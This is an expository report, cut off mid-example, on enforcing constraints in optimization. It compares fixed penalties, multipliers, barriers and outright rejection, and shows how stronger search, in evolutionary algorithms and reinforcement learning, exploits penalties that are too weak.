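# Penalties versus outright rejection: how constraints hold up under strong optimization

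## The constrained problem and the ways to enforce a limit

Constrained optimization is the search for the best option among those that satisfy a given set of rules. Engineers, schedulers, economists and machine-learning researchers all rely on it, because few practical choices are free of limits on money, material, time or safety. The option itself is a list of numbers, x, such as the dimensions of a part. A formula f, the objective, gives each x a score, and a second formula g expresses the rule. The standard form of the problem is

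minimize f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0.

A weight limit of 1,000 kilograms, for instance, becomes "weight minus 1,000 is at most zero". The form also covers maximization problems, which become minimizations when the sign of f is flipped, and exact equalities, since h(x) = 0 can be rewritten as |h(x)| − ε ≤ 0 with a very small tolerance ε. Coello Coello (2002), in *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms*, describes this conversion of equalities as the normal approach in his field. Some texts, including *Theory of Constrained Optimization*, write constraints the other way round, as c(x) ≥ 0, so readers need to check the direction of the inequality before comparing formulas.

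A candidate x is feasible if it satisfies every constraint and infeasible if it breaks any of them. The feasible set contains all feasible candidates. The constraint boundary is the set of points where g(x) is zero, and a constraint that holds with equality at the solution is active there. *An Introduction to Optimization* (Andréasson, Evgrafov and Patriksson, 2005) gives the example of a hospital ward that wants to employ as few wardens as possible. The six four-hour periods of the day need 8, 10, 12, 10, 8 and 6 wardens, and each warden works an eight-hour shift. The minimum is 28 wardens. In one optimal plan, 4, 6, 6, 4, 4 and 4 wardens start in successive periods. Five of the six staffing constraints are then active, while the last period has two more wardens than it needs.

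### A welded beam

A standard engineering test problem that Coello Coello reproduces gives the designer an obvious reason to break the rules. The designer must weld a steel bar to a support at the lowest cost, and the bar must carry a load of 6,000 pounds, 14 inches out. The designer can vary four dimensions: the thickness and length of the weld, and the height and thickness of the bar. Seven inequalities limit these choices. Among other things, the bending stress in the bar may not exceed 30,000 pounds per square inch (psi), the end of the bar may not sag by more than a quarter of an inch, and the bar must not buckle.

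For a bar of height t and thickness b, both in inches, the bending stress is 504,000/(b·t²) psi. A bar 8 inches high and 0.30 inches thick has a stress of 26,250 psi, well below the 30,000 psi limit. Reducing the thickness to 0.25 inches raises the stress to 31,500 psi, which is 1,500 psi over the limit. The cost of the bar is proportional to its thickness, so the thinner bar costs a sixth less.

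That excess is the violation, the amount by which a candidate exceeds a limit:

v(x) = max(0, g(x)).

The violation is zero for every feasible candidate, no matter how far within the limit the candidate is. With several constraints, the usual practice is to add up the violations, but their units can differ, and 1,500 psi of excess stress would swamp a tenth of an inch of excess sag. *Constraint-handling in nature-inspired numerical optimization* (Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello, 2011) therefore gives a sum that first puts each constraint on a common scale.

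The checker is the procedure used in practice to determine whether a candidate is feasible. For the beam, it is a few lines of arithmetic. For an aircraft part or a groundwater system, it may be a simulation so slow that it takes up most of the search's computing time. The checker can differ from the intended rule. In the beam example, the search is constrained by the formula above, which is an estimate of the stress in real steel.

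### Hard and soft constraints

"Hard" and "soft" have no settled meanings when applied to constraints. In *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization*, Le Digabel and Wild (2015) collected the uses they found in the literature. Under one textbook convention, a constraint is hard if it prohibits any violation, and soft if violations are allowed and the objective includes a penalty for them. Other authors call a constraint soft when it need not hold accurately, or when it need not hold at every step of the search. These are different properties. For example, a spending limit may have to hold to the last cent in the final plan, even though the search can pass through any number of over-budget plans before reaching it.

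Le Digabel and Wild distinguish relaxable from unrelaxable constraints. If a candidate violates a relaxable constraint, such as a budget, the simulation still returns meaningful numbers. Intermediate candidates may violate it, but the final solution must satisfy it. An unrelaxable constraint must hold for the numbers to mean anything. In their example, if a chemical concentration falls below zero, the simulation stops and returns no usable value for any other output.

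In this report, a hard constraint is one that the final answer must satisfy, and a soft constraint is one that the people who set the problem will let a candidate break at some penalty. Both terms describe what those people want, which often doesn't match how they choose to enforce it. The stress limit on the beam is clearly hard, since nobody wants a beam that is even slightly too weak, however cheap it is. Yet in one of his experiments Coello Coello enforced it as if it were soft, with a penalty coefficient of 50.

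Two further distinctions from Le Digabel and Wild matter for enforcement. The first is whether the checker returns an amount or only a yes or no. A simulator might, for example, report whether power consumption stayed under 100 watts but not what it was. Some constraints are measured only when they are met. If a program must finish within 10 seconds and the operator cuts it off at that point, a successful run shows how much time was left, but a failed run doesn't show how much longer it would have taken.

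The other distinction is between constraints that appear in the problem statement and hidden ones that do not. If the objective involves the logarithm of x and nobody wrote down that x must be positive, a simulation crash reveals the constraint. Le Digabel and Wild add that a violation of a hidden constraint may also go unnoticed.

### Two kinds of search

Evolutionary search is a family of methods modeled on natural selection. The algorithm keeps a population of candidates and produces new ones by combining the numbers of two parents (crossover) and making random changes (mutation). Selection favors candidates with better scores as parents of the next generation, and the cycle repeats. In Coello Coello's beam experiments, the population was usually 50 and the cycle repeated 100 times, for 5,000 evaluations in all. The method needs only scores to compare, not derivatives. It has no built-in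 way to handle constraints, so users have to work them into the comparison. *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2009) points out that most constraint-handling techniques do this by changing the ranking of candidates and thereby the pressure of selection.

Reinforcement learning searches for a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action or to probabilities over actions. The policy is now often a neural network. As it acts, the environment returns a numerical reward, and the learning algorithm maximizes the expected total reward by making actions that lead to more reward more probable. A constraint often sets a ceiling on the expected amount of something undesirable, such as the number of collisions a robot has per hour. Because the ceiling applies to the average, a policy can stay within it and still occasionally have an hour with many collisions.

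### One small problem, five methods

A problem with a single variable is enough to show how the methods of enforcement differ:

minimize (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1.

In standard form, the constraint function is g(x) = x − 1. Without the constraint, the best choice is x = 2, where the objective is zero, but that point is infeasible. On the feasible side, the objective falls as x rises, from 4 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, so the solution is x = 1 and the constraint is active there. Violating the constraint would lower the objective further, to 0.25 at x = 1.5 (a violation of 0.5) and to zero at x = 2 (a violation of 1).

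Suppose the search proposes x = 1.5. The methods respond to it as follows.

| Method | What it does with x = 1.5 (objective 0.25, violation 0.5) | What the search receives back |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Adds a charge at a rate c chosen in advance, for a score of 0.25 + 0.5c | One number that blends objective and violation |
| Adjusting multiplier | Adds a charge at the current rate λ, and raises λ while violations persist | A blended number whose terms change from round to round |
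| Barrier | Gives it an infinite score; feasible candidates very close to x = 1 already score badly | A warning on the feasible side, nothing usable beyond the limit |
| Feasibility-first ranking | Places it below every feasible candidate, and among infeasible ones by its violation | A rank, in which the objective value of 0.25 plays no part |
| Outright rejection | Discards it | The bare fact of failure |

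The last column of the table matters as much as the middle one. Outright rejection, which evolutionary computation calls the death penalty, requires the least from the checker, only a yes or a no. Although it looks like the safest method in the table, Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello point out that it keeps the search from using valuable information in the infeasible candidates. For example, if the checker rejects both x = 1.1 and x = 5, the search gets no information showing that one of them was nearly feasible.

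A penalty can be just as uninformative if the checker returns no amounts. Coello Coello lists three bases for a penalty: infeasibility alone, the amount of the violation, and the effort of repairing the candidate. If a simulator reports only whether a power limit was kept or broken, the amount is unavailable, and the obvious fallback is a fixed penalty. The software package NOMAD, as Le Digabel and Wild describe it, handles constraints differently depending on their type. It treats relaxable simulation constraints gradually where it can measure the violation, and applies an "extreme barrier" to most of the rest, including hidden constraints. Despite its name, an extreme barrier is a form of outright rejection. It gives infeasible candidates an infinite score and leaves the scores of feasible ones unchanged, however close they are to the limit.

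*A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques for Dynamic Constrained Optimization Problems* (2018) classes penalty functions as strict, along with feasibility-first rules. This can't be true of penalties in general, because their strictness depends on the penalty rate c. At c = 1, the candidate x = 1.5 scores 0.75 and beats the correct answer, x = 1, which scores 1. At c = 3, it scores 1.75 and loses. Feasibility-first ranking always puts x = 1.5 behind x = 1, because x = 1.5 breaks the limit.

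### Two senses of search power

People call a search "stronger" for two different reasons, and a method of enforcing a limit may work under one kind of strength but fail under the other.

One is convergence, in which the search gets closer to the formula's optimum while the formula and the available candidates stay the same. Ordinary searches leave considerable room to get closer. In Coello Coello's beam experiments, repeated runs with a fixed penalty all minimized the same formula, but their best designs cost anywhere from 2.05 to 4.57. A method that set its penalties differently and used 900,000 evaluations, compared with 5,000 for the fixed penalty, found a design costing 1.75.

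Whether better convergence helps enforce the constraint depends on where the penalized formula has its optimum. In the small problem with a penalty of 3 per unit of violation, exceeding the limit by d improves the objective by 2d − d² but adds a penalty of 3d, which is always larger. The optimum is therefore at x = 1, and a better search ends up closer to it. With a penalty of 1 per unit, the optimum is at x = 1.5, so a better search violates the limit more reliably. A poor search that stopped at x = 0.9 would have satisfied the limit by luck, and anyone who tested the penalty only with that search would have thought it worked.

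The other sense of stronger optimization is reach, meaning that the search can propose candidates that were not available before. Some of these may gain much more from violating the limit. Suppose the search can now propose a candidate z that is off the original line, with a violation of 1 and an objective value of −10. The same penalty of 3 per unit, which was large enough for every point on the line, gives z a score of −7, against 1 for the correct answer, so the search selects z. Outright rejection would still discard z, provided the checker recognizes it as infeasible.

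Martins and Ning warn in *Engineering Design Optimization* that an optimizer tends to exploit any weakness in the formulation. In one of their examples, a structure's weight is minimized with no lower bound on thickness, so the optimizer makes the thickness negative to get a negative weight. The missing bound matters only when the search can try any real number. A designer choosing from a catalogue of rolled plates wouldn't have this problem, because every plate in it has a positive thickness.

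More computing power often increases both kinds of strength at once, so they are easy to confuse. A longer run on the beam problem mostly tests convergence, since the four dimensions and their allowed ranges stay the same. It shows little about how the same penalty would perform if the search could also change the material, the shape of the bar or the way the load is attached.

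## Why the best solutions lie at the edge of what is allowed

In the welded-beam problem, the cost falls as the bar gets thinner, so without constraints the cheapest design would have no bar at all. If bending stress is the only constraint, the thinnest allowed bar 8 inches high is 0.2625 inches thick, where the stress is exactly at the limit of 30,000 psi. A bar 0.30 inches thick is also within the limit, but it can't be the cheapest, because a slightly thinner bar would still be allowed and would cost less.

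The same reasoning works for any problem with continuous functions. Suppose x* is an optimal solution with slack in every constraint, so that each gᵢ(x*) is below zero. A small enough step in any direction changes each gᵢ by less than its slack, so every point in some neighborhood of x* is feasible. None of those points has a lower value of the objective f, because x* is the best feasible point. Therefore x* is a local minimum of f even without the constraints.

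So if no unconstrained local minimum of f is feasible, every solution has at least one active constraint. In the problem from the previous section, minimizing (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1, the only unconstrained local minimum is x = 2, which is infeasible, so the solution is at the limit, x = 1.

The argument requires that a solution exists and that the variables can change by arbitrarily small amounts. Simple bounds on the variables, such as x ≥ 0, count as constraints here. The argument is useful only for inequalities, since Coello Coello and others in his field already treat an equality as active at every feasible point.

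### Linear problems and their corners

In a linear program, the objective is a weighted sum of the variables, and each constraint limits such a sum. The objective has the same slope everywhere, so unless all its weights are zero, it has no local optimum without the constraints, and every solution lies on the boundary. In most cases, at least one solution lies at a vertex, a corner where enough constraints meet to fix the value of every variable.

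Suppose a workshop earns $300 on each table and $200 on each bench. It can finish four pieces a week and has tabletops for three tables. If it starts with one of each, it earns $500 and can earn more by making more of both. At two tables and two benches, it earns $1,000 and reaches the four-piece limit. It can still earn $100 more by staying at that limit and replacing a bench with a table. At three tables and one bench, it earns $1,100 and has used all its tabletops. Any further change either loses money or breaks a limit.

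If tables and benches both earned $300, the swap wouldn't change the total earned, and all the plans along that edge would tie, including the corners at both ends. *Week 2 Lecture Notes*, from an MIT course, gives the exact condition. If the feasible set is nonempty and contains no infinite straight line, then for any linear cost, either the cost can fall without bound or some corner is optimal. A strip with 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y unrestricted contains such a line and has no corners, so minimizing x over it makes every point on the edge x = 0 optimal. Most practical problems avoid this case because their quantities can't be negative.

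### The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions

When the functions curve, the solution may lie partway along a boundary, with no corner to mark it. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions are a test for such points. They attach a number λᵢ, the Lagrange multiplier, to each constraint. Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, in *Convex Optimization*, state them for differentiable functions:

1. x satisfies every constraint: gᵢ(x) ≤ 0.
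2. No multiplier is negative: λᵢ ≥ 0.
3. For each constraint, either the multiplier or the slack is zero: λᵢ·gᵢ(x) = 0.
4. The slopes balance: ∇f(x) + Σ λᵢ∇gᵢ(x) = 0, where ∇ denotes the gradient, the list of slopes in each variable.

Equality constraints add similar terms to the last condition, with multipliers of either sign.

The third condition, complementary slackness, sets the multiplier to zero for any constraint that holds with strict inequality, so the fourth condition involves only the active constraints. The fourth condition allows f to decrease in some directions, but only if each of them leads out of the feasible set, at least to first order.

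In the small problem, the slope of the objective is 2(x − 2) and the slope of the constraint is 1, so the fourth condition becomes 2(x − 2) + λ = 0. The third condition requires either λ = 0 or x = 1. If λ = 0, then x = 2, which is infeasible. If x = 1, then λ = 2, and all four conditions hold.

For a convex problem, meaning roughly that the objective is bowl-shaped and the feasible set has no dents or gaps, Boyd and colleagues show that any point satisfying all four conditions is optimal. The converse, that an optimal point must satisfy all four, needs a further assumption. The usual one is Slater's condition, which requires a feasible point with slack in every inequality. Here x = 0 is such a point, but the problem "minimize x subject to x² ≤ 0" has none. Its only feasible point, x = 0, is the solution, yet the fourth condition would require 1 + λ·0 = 0, which is impossible. In a non-convex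 problem, a point can satisfy all four conditions and still be far from the best.

### The multiplier as a shadow price

The multiplier has a practical meaning. Suppose the limit in the small problem moves from 1 to 1 + u, for some u up to 1. The best choice is now x = 1 + u, with an objective of

(1 − u)² = 1 − 2u + u².

Loosening the limit by 0.01 lowers the best objective from 1 to 0.9801. The improvement of 0.0199 is about 2 × 0.01, where 2 is the multiplier. Economists call this rate a shadow price, because it is the most someone should pay per unit for a slightly looser limit. In the workshop, the capacity to finish a fifth piece would add a bench and $200. A fourth tabletop would replace a bench with a table and add $100. More glue would add nothing if the workshop always has some left over.

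The multiplier gives an accurate estimate only for small changes to the limit. Loosening the limit by 0.5 improves the objective by 0.75, and tightening it by 0.5 worsens the objective by 1.25, while the estimate from the multiplier is 1 in both cases. For convex problems that meet Slater's condition, Boyd and colleagues prove that the best value after a change of u is never below the old value minus λu. The multiplier can therefore overstate the benefit of a looser limit and understate the harm of a tighter one, but never the reverse.

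A shadow price also measures the gain from violating a constraint slightly. Breaking a limit by 0.01 allows exactly the same points as loosening it by 0.01, so in the small problem a small violation can improve the objective by about 2 per unit. If a constraint has slack at the best solution, a small violation near that solution gains nothing.

### How search power closes the gap

So far the solution has been the exact optimum, which an ordinary search only approaches. A simple model shows how the distance to the limit shrinks as the search gets stronger. Suppose a search draws N candidates x uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and keeps the best. Suppose the limit is at 1 and value rises with x, as it does on that interval in the small problem.

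The best candidate is at or below some level m only if all N candidates are, which has probability mᴺ. The average distance between the best candidate and the limit is the area under that curve from 0 to 1:

∫₀¹ mᴺ dm = 1/(N + 1).

N random candidates divide the interval into N + 1 gaps of equal average length, and the last gap separates the best candidate from the limit. That gap averages 0.1 with 9 candidates and 0.001 with 999. The chance that the best candidate lies within 0.01 of the limit rises from about 9 percent to more than 99.99 percent.

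In the small problem, increasing the number of candidates from 9 to 999 improves the winner's average score only modestly, from about 1.22 to 1.002, but shrinks its margin from the limit by 99 percent. This matters if x is subject to error, because a margin of 0.001 gives almost no protection against a mistake in measurement or manufacture.

Random sampling gets close this quickly only when there is one variable. If two variables both add value and each has a limit of 1, the best of 999 random pairs falls short of the corner, where both equal 1, by about 0.04 in total. With 20 variables, random sampling would hardly get near the corner. Evolutionary search does better, but it can still be difficult to reach the boundary precisely.

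### Active constraints in a standard test set

The theory leaves open how often constraints are active in practice. *Problem Definitions and Evaluation Criteria for the CEC 2006 Special Session* (Liang, Runarsson and colleagues, 2006) collects 24 problems for a competition between evolutionary algorithms and lists the number of active constraints at the best-known solution of each. The listed number is above zero for 21 of the 24, all except g08, g12 and g19. The entry for g19 appears to be a mistake, because all five of its published constraints equal almost exactly zero at the published solution. With that correction, the count is 22 of 24.

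This overstates the evidence, because 11 of the problems contain equalities, which are active by definition. (One of these, g20, has no known feasible solution.) A fairer count covers only the 13 problems that have inequalities alone. Of these, 11 have an active constraint at the best-known solution, or 10 if the entry for g19 is correct. These include g02, whose constraint Liang and colleagues count as active in their table but describe elsewhere as close to active.

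A selection of the 13 shows how little the size of the feasible set has to do with it.

| Problem | Variables | Share of the search space that is feasible | Inequalities | Active at the best-known solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g02 | 20 | 99.9971% | 2 | 1 |
| g24 | 2 | 79.6556% | 2 | 2 |
| g04 | 5 | 52.1230% | 6 | 2 |
| g12 | 3 | 4.7713% | 1 | 0 |
| g08 | 2 | 0.8560% | 2 | 0 |
| g06 | 2 | 0.0066% | 2 | 2 |
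| g10 | 8 | 0.0010% | 6 | 6 |

In g02, a randomly chosen point is almost certain to be feasible, but the best solution then known was right at the constraint's limit. Anyone who judged the constraint by random trials would have concluded that it hardly mattered. In g08, fewer than one point in a hundred is feasible, yet the best feasible point is not at the limit of any constraint.

The table also leaves out the bounds on individual variables, so it understates how constrained some solutions are. The best solution of g04 has two active constraints, and three of its five variables are at their bounds. That makes five active limits for five variables, as at a vertex of a linear program, although the problem isn't linear.

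Still, these are test problems, many of them from textbooks and earlier collections, not a random sample of practical work. Liang and colleagues note that penalty functions do poorly when the optimum is on the boundary, so problems of that kind make useful tests. The count supports the claim that the optimum is usually on the boundary for problems that researchers consider worth testing on, but it can't give a rate for engineering or business problems in general.

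### Searching on the boundary itself

If the best solution is probably on the boundary, a search could save effort by looking only there. Schoenauer and Michalewicz made this argument in *Evolutionary Computation at the Edge of Feasibility* (1996). They blamed many disappointing results in constrained evolutionary search on its inability to search the boundary precisely. They proposed boundary operators, which are versions of crossover and mutation that turn points on the boundary into other points on the boundary. The initial population must also be on the boundary.

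One of their test cases, on which Michalewicz, Nazhiyath and Michalewicz had first tried searching only the boundary, is the problem that later became g02. Its important constraint requires the product of all the variables to be at least 0.75. Take two parents with two variables each, (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), both with a product of exactly 0.75. Ordinary averaging gives (1, 1), whose product is 1, so the offspring has left the boundary. Geometrical crossover multiplies powers of the parents' values instead:

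zᵢ = xᵢᵃ · yᵢ¹⁻ᵃ, with a drawn at random between 0 and 1.

The product of the new values is 0.75ᵃ × 0.75¹⁻ᵃ, which is 0.75 for every a. With a = ½, both values are about 0.866. Mutation multiplies one variable by a random factor and divides another by the same factor, which also leaves the product unchanged.

With 20 variables, where higher values are better, the boundary search reached 0.80 in every run, and its best result was 0.803553. An earlier genetic algorithm with a penalty had reached about 0.76. The comparison somewhat favors the boundary search, which took up to 4,000 generations of 30 candidates to reach 0.80, while the earlier algorithm used 20,000 evaluations. Ten years later, the best value that Liang and colleagues knew of was 0.803619, less than 0.0001 above the boundary search's best.

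How the search stays on the boundary affects the results considerably. *Boundary Operators for Constrained Parameter Optimization Problems*, a follow-up by Schoenauer and Michalewicz, compared five sets of operators on a sphere, where the squares of the variables must sum to 1. One set used ordinary crossover and mutation, then "repaired" each offspring by scaling it back onto the sphere. Another mixed the parents' squared values, which keeps the sum at 1 automatically. On a product function with 100 variables, the operators designed for the sphere did best and repair did poorly. Schoenauer and Michalewicz suggest that repair can drag an offspring back towards its parent, which disrupts the mechanism that adjusts the size of mutations. The ranking didn't hold for every function. On one, adding crossover made the results worse, and on a rotated version of that function, operators based on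 slicing the sphere with a plane did best in one setting.

All of this depends on having a formula for the boundary. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello acknowledge that special operators get competitive results but consider their limited applicability the main drawback. Coello Coello adds that for many problems given to evolutionary algorithms, nobody knows exactly where the boundary is, because the constraints are outputs of a simulator. A search confined to the boundary also can't find an optimum in the interior, so Schoenauer and Michalewicz suggest running another algorithm on the interior whenever it is not certain that a constraint is active.

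### Optima with room to spare

Some constraints never bind. Besides its limit on the product, g02 limits the sum of the variables to 150, but at the best-known solution the sum is only about 30. If the limit in the small problem were x ≤ 3 instead of x ≤ 1, the solution would be x = 2, with a multiplier of zero, and a stronger search would settle closer to 2. A stronger search moves the result towards a limit only where the objective is still improving at that limit.

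In g12, the feasible set consists of 729 separate balls of radius 0.25, centered on the points whose three coordinates are whole numbers from 1 to 9. The objective is best at (5, 5, 5), the center of one of the balls, so the constraint doesn't affect the answer. This is partly an accident of the design. If the objective had been best at (5.5, 5.5, 5.5), that point would have fallen between the balls, and the solutions would have been on the surfaces of the eight nearest ones.

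Whole-number problems can leave slack for a different reason. A buyer with $1,000 who wants as many $300 machines as possible buys three and has $100 left. The budget constraint isn't active, and another $50 wouldn't help, but another $200 would buy a fourth machine. The proof at the start of this section doesn't apply, because the buyer can't take a small step towards a fourth machine.

The remaining exception is g08, whose objective has many separate peaks and valleys. The best-known solution, at roughly (1.23, 4.25), is at the bottom of a valley that happens to be feasible. Both constraints have slack there, so both multipliers are zero. The constraints are still necessary, because the objective is about −0.096 at that solution but about −597 at (0.1, 0.1), which breaks both constraints. A search that takes small steps from the best feasible point won't reach that region, but one that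 can propose any point in the permitted square will, and only the two constraints keep it from choosing a point there.

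## Fixed penalties and when a violation is worth its cost

A fixed penalty adds a term for violation to the objective, scaled by a coefficient chosen in advance, so any ordinary search method can minimize the sum. Coello Coello traces the idea to the mathematician Richard Courant in the 1940s. Whether the minimum of the sum stays within the limit depends on the shape of the penalty term, the size of the coefficient and how much exceeding the limit improves the original objective.

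### Quadratic and absolute-value penalties

The usual choices are to charge for the square of the violation or for the violation itself. In the small problem, minimizing (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1, the quadratic penalty gives the sum

(x − 2)² + r·max(0, x − 1)².

Beyond the limit, the slope of this sum is 2(x − 2) + 2r(x − 1), which is zero at

x = 1 + 1/(1 + r).

Suppose we minimize (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1, and replace the limit with a penalty of r(x − 1)² for exceeding it. With r = 9 the minimum is at x = 1.1, and with r = 99 it is at x = 1.01. Exceeding the limit by d improves the objective by 2d − d² and adds a penalty of rd². At r = 99, an excess of 0.001 improves the objective by about 0.002 and adds a penalty of about 0.0001, so the gain is about twenty times the penalty. A larger r narrows the range of worthwhile violations, but every finite r leaves some violation because the penalty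 grows so slowly near the limit.

The absolute-value penalty charges in proportion to the violation:

(x − 2)² + c·max(0, x − 1).

Beyond the limit, the slope of the sum is 2(x − 2) + c. If c is below 2, the minimum is at x = 2 − c/2, a violation of 1 − c/2. For example, c = 1.8 gives x = 1.1. If c is 2 or more, the sum rises from the limit onwards, so the minimum is exactly x = 1. Raising c further, to 3 or 300, doesn't move it. Optimization theorists call a penalty exact if some finite coefficient gives the constrained solution.

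The threshold of 2 is also the Lagrange multiplier of this problem, so the penalty per unit of violation has to match the rate at which a small violation improves the objective.

### The condition for an exact penalty

A coefficient is large enough if no infeasible candidate ends up with a better score than the best feasible one. Let f* be the best feasible objective value and v(x) the violation. Then f(x) + c·v(x) must be at least f* for every infeasible x, which means

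c ≥ (f* − f(x)) / v(x) for every infeasible x.

The right-hand side is the gain per unit of violation. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (Dolgopolik, 2018) shows that the threshold is the least upper bound of this ratio, and that the penalty is exact if and only if that bound is finite. At the threshold, an infeasible candidate may tie with the solution, so the safe choice is a larger coefficient.

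For the absolute-value penalty in the small problem, the ratio is (2d − d²)/d = 2 − d, which never exceeds 2. For the quadratic penalty it is (2d − d²)/d² = 2/d − 1, which grows without bound as d shrinks. Dolgopolik shows that smooth penalties in general have this defect. A smooth penalty is at its minimum on the limit, so its slope there is zero and a small violation adds almost no penalty. Such a penalty can be exact only if the objective is flat at the solution, which it usually isn't. An exact penalty therefore normally needs a kink at the limit.

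In a convex problem, the points near the solution determine how large the penalty coefficient must be. In a nonconvex problem, the violation that gains the most per unit may be far away. In one of Dolgopolik's examples, the constraint is x ≤ 0, and the objective to be minimized is −x when x ≤ 0 and −x² − 2x when x > 0. The best feasible point is x = 0, and any coefficient above 2 rules out nearby violations. But a violation of size x lowers the objective by x² + 2x, or 2 + x per unit, so larger violations require a larger coefficient. With a coefficient of 10, a search limited to violations below 8 stays at x = 0, but a search that can reach x = 9 finds a better score there, −9 instead of 0, and violates the constraint. If x has no upper bound, no coefficient is large enough.

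### How larger gains defeat a fixed charge

The required coefficient also depends on the scale of the objective. If the objective in the small problem becomes a(x − 2)², its slope at the limit is a times as steep, and the required coefficient rises from 2 to 2a. A coefficient of 2.5 is enough at a = 1. At a = 5 the search needs a coefficient of 10 to stay within the limit, and with 2.5 it goes to

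x = 2 − c/(2a) = 1.75.

The score there is about 2.19, compared with 5 at x = 1, even though the limit and the coefficient are the same. For the welded beam, a fivefold rise in the price of steel would have the same effect, because removing the same thickness would save five times as much.

A fixed penalty, the same for a violation of any size, fails more abruptly. In the small problem with a = 1, a violation can gain at most 1, at x = 2, so a fixed penalty of 1.5 keeps the search at the limit. With a = 5, the same violation gains 5, which exceeds the penalty. The search then goes all the way to x = 2, because the penalty doesn't grow as x moves further past the limit.

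In general, a penalty deters violations only while it exceeds the largest gain the search can find by violating the constraint. When the gain is larger, the optimizer does better by breaking the constraint and accepting the penalty, as people and firms sometimes do with fines. The candidate z, which lies off the original line, has a violation of 1 and an objective value of −10. It gains 11 over the correct answer, so the coefficient would have to be above 11, although 2 is enough for every point on the line. Even testing every point on the line would not have revealed the higher number.

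Published reward functions for self-driving cars penalize crashes far less than their designers would presumably want. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) calculated, for nine of these functions, the total reward for a car that stays parked and for one that crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the crashing car the higher total.

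Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash before parking it would earn more reward than driving it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward is 10 for a completed trip, -100 for a crash and 0 for parking. Driving then breaks even at ten completed trips per crash. Even under the strictest of the nine functions, driving would still earn more than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. That estimate is rough, and one of the nine functions was for a racing video game, but neither comes close to explaining a factor of 2,000.

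Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final system for longer than the trial versions. If so, designers are testing the penalty against a weaker search than the one it later has to restrain.

### Setting the penalty very high

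An obvious reply is to make the coefficient enormous, and there are good reasons to err on the high side. Dolgopolik gives a standard result that raising the coefficient never increases the violation at the exact minimum. A coefficient that is too low can also cause worse problems than a modest violation. *Numerical Optimization*, a lecture handout, minimizes −5x₁² + x₂² subject to x₁ = 1, with the penalty (μ/2)(x₁ − 1)². If μ is below 10, the objective falls faster than the penalty rises, so the sum has no minimum and the search can keep improving its score by moving further from x₁ = 1. At μ = 20 the minimum is at x₁ = 2, and at μ = 110 it is at x₁ = 1.1.

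A large coefficient makes the minimum harder to find. Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, repeatedly moves x downhill by a step size times the slope. In the small problem with a quadratic penalty, the curvature is 2 on the feasible side and 2 + 2r beyond the limit. A fixed step size must be below 1/(1 + r), or the search will overshoot the minimum by more with each step. At r = 99, the largest safe step size is just under 0.01, and a search starting from x = 0 takes about 35 steps to reach the limit. At r = 9,999, the violation is a hundred times smaller, but the search takes about 3,500 steps.

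With several variables, the usual measure of this problem is the condition number, the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest. The lecture notes *Penalty methods* give a two-variable example with a condition number of about 25ρ/4, where ρ is the penalty coefficient, or about 625 at ρ = 100 and 62,500 at ρ = 10,000. *Penalty methods and augmented Lagrangian methods for nonlinear programming*, a set of Oxford lecture slides, shows that with equality constraints, one curvature per constraint generally tends to infinity as the penalty grows. Solvers that use second derivatives can rearrange their equations to avoid much of the problem, but neural networks have too many variables for most such solvers.

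An absolute-value penalty doesn't need an enormous coefficient to be exact, but a user who doesn't know the threshold may choose one anyway. Suppose c = 1,000 and the step size is 0.01. At x = 1.001, barely over the limit, the slope is about 998, so the next step moves the search to about −8.98. It then needs about 120 steps to return to the limit, where it may cross slightly and jump back again.

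*Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a driving system with a huge penalty for collisions. The penalty at speed v is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), which is 36,500 at the top speed of 6 meters per second. Standing still is penalized by 4 per time step, so a collision at full speed is penalized as much as 9,125 time steps without moving. The system had to learn a value function, an estimate of the total reward to come from any situation, and the collision penalty made this estimate change drastically near collisions. To make the penalty workable, the designers split the function into two smoother parts, one for collisions and one for everything else, learned them separately and added the results.

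High penalties can also keep a learner from gathering the experience it needs. With a reward of 10 per completed trip and a penalty of 100,000 per crash, driving is better than parking only for a car that completes more than 10,000 trips per crash. A beginner crashes far more often than that, so the best policy it can find is to stay parked, which gives it no practice at driving. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this argument for smaller penalties and suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true level as the driving improves.

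Evolutionary search has a similar difficulty. According to Coello Coello, a very high penalty quickly drives the population into the interior of the feasible set and then keeps it from moving back to the boundary. It can also trap the population in one feasible region when there are several. In the test problem g12, the feasible set consists of 729 separate balls, and a search that takes small steps must pass through infeasible points to move between them. If the penalty outweighs any difference in the objective, selection removes every candidate that starts to cross.

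Researchers therefore often recommend the minimum penalty rule, which sets the penalty just above the level at which infeasible candidates would win. Coello Coello notes that the rule is hard to apply where the boundary of the feasible region is unknown. It also leaves almost no margin for violations that gain more than any found so far, so the coefficient that makes the current search most effective may be the first to fail under a stronger one.

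### Charging for the quantity itself

Machine-learning systems often add the constrained quantity to the objective, whether or not it exceeds the limit. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, call this fixed weighted-sum penalization and argue against using it for non-negotiable requirements. In the small problem, the weighted sum is (x − 2)² + c(x − 1). The second term penalizes values of x above 1, but it also rewards values below 1. The minimum is at x = 2 − c/2, so c = 2 gives the correct answer, x = 1, while c = 3 gives x = 0.5, well inside the limit. The weighted sum therefore works only when c is exactly 2, whereas the absolute-value penalty works for any coefficient of at least 2.

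In a convex problem that has Lagrange multipliers, there is at least a correct coefficient to look for. Ramirez and colleagues give an example, adapted from Degrave and Korshunova, in which there is none:

minimize cos x subject to sin x ≤ e, for x between 0 and π/2,

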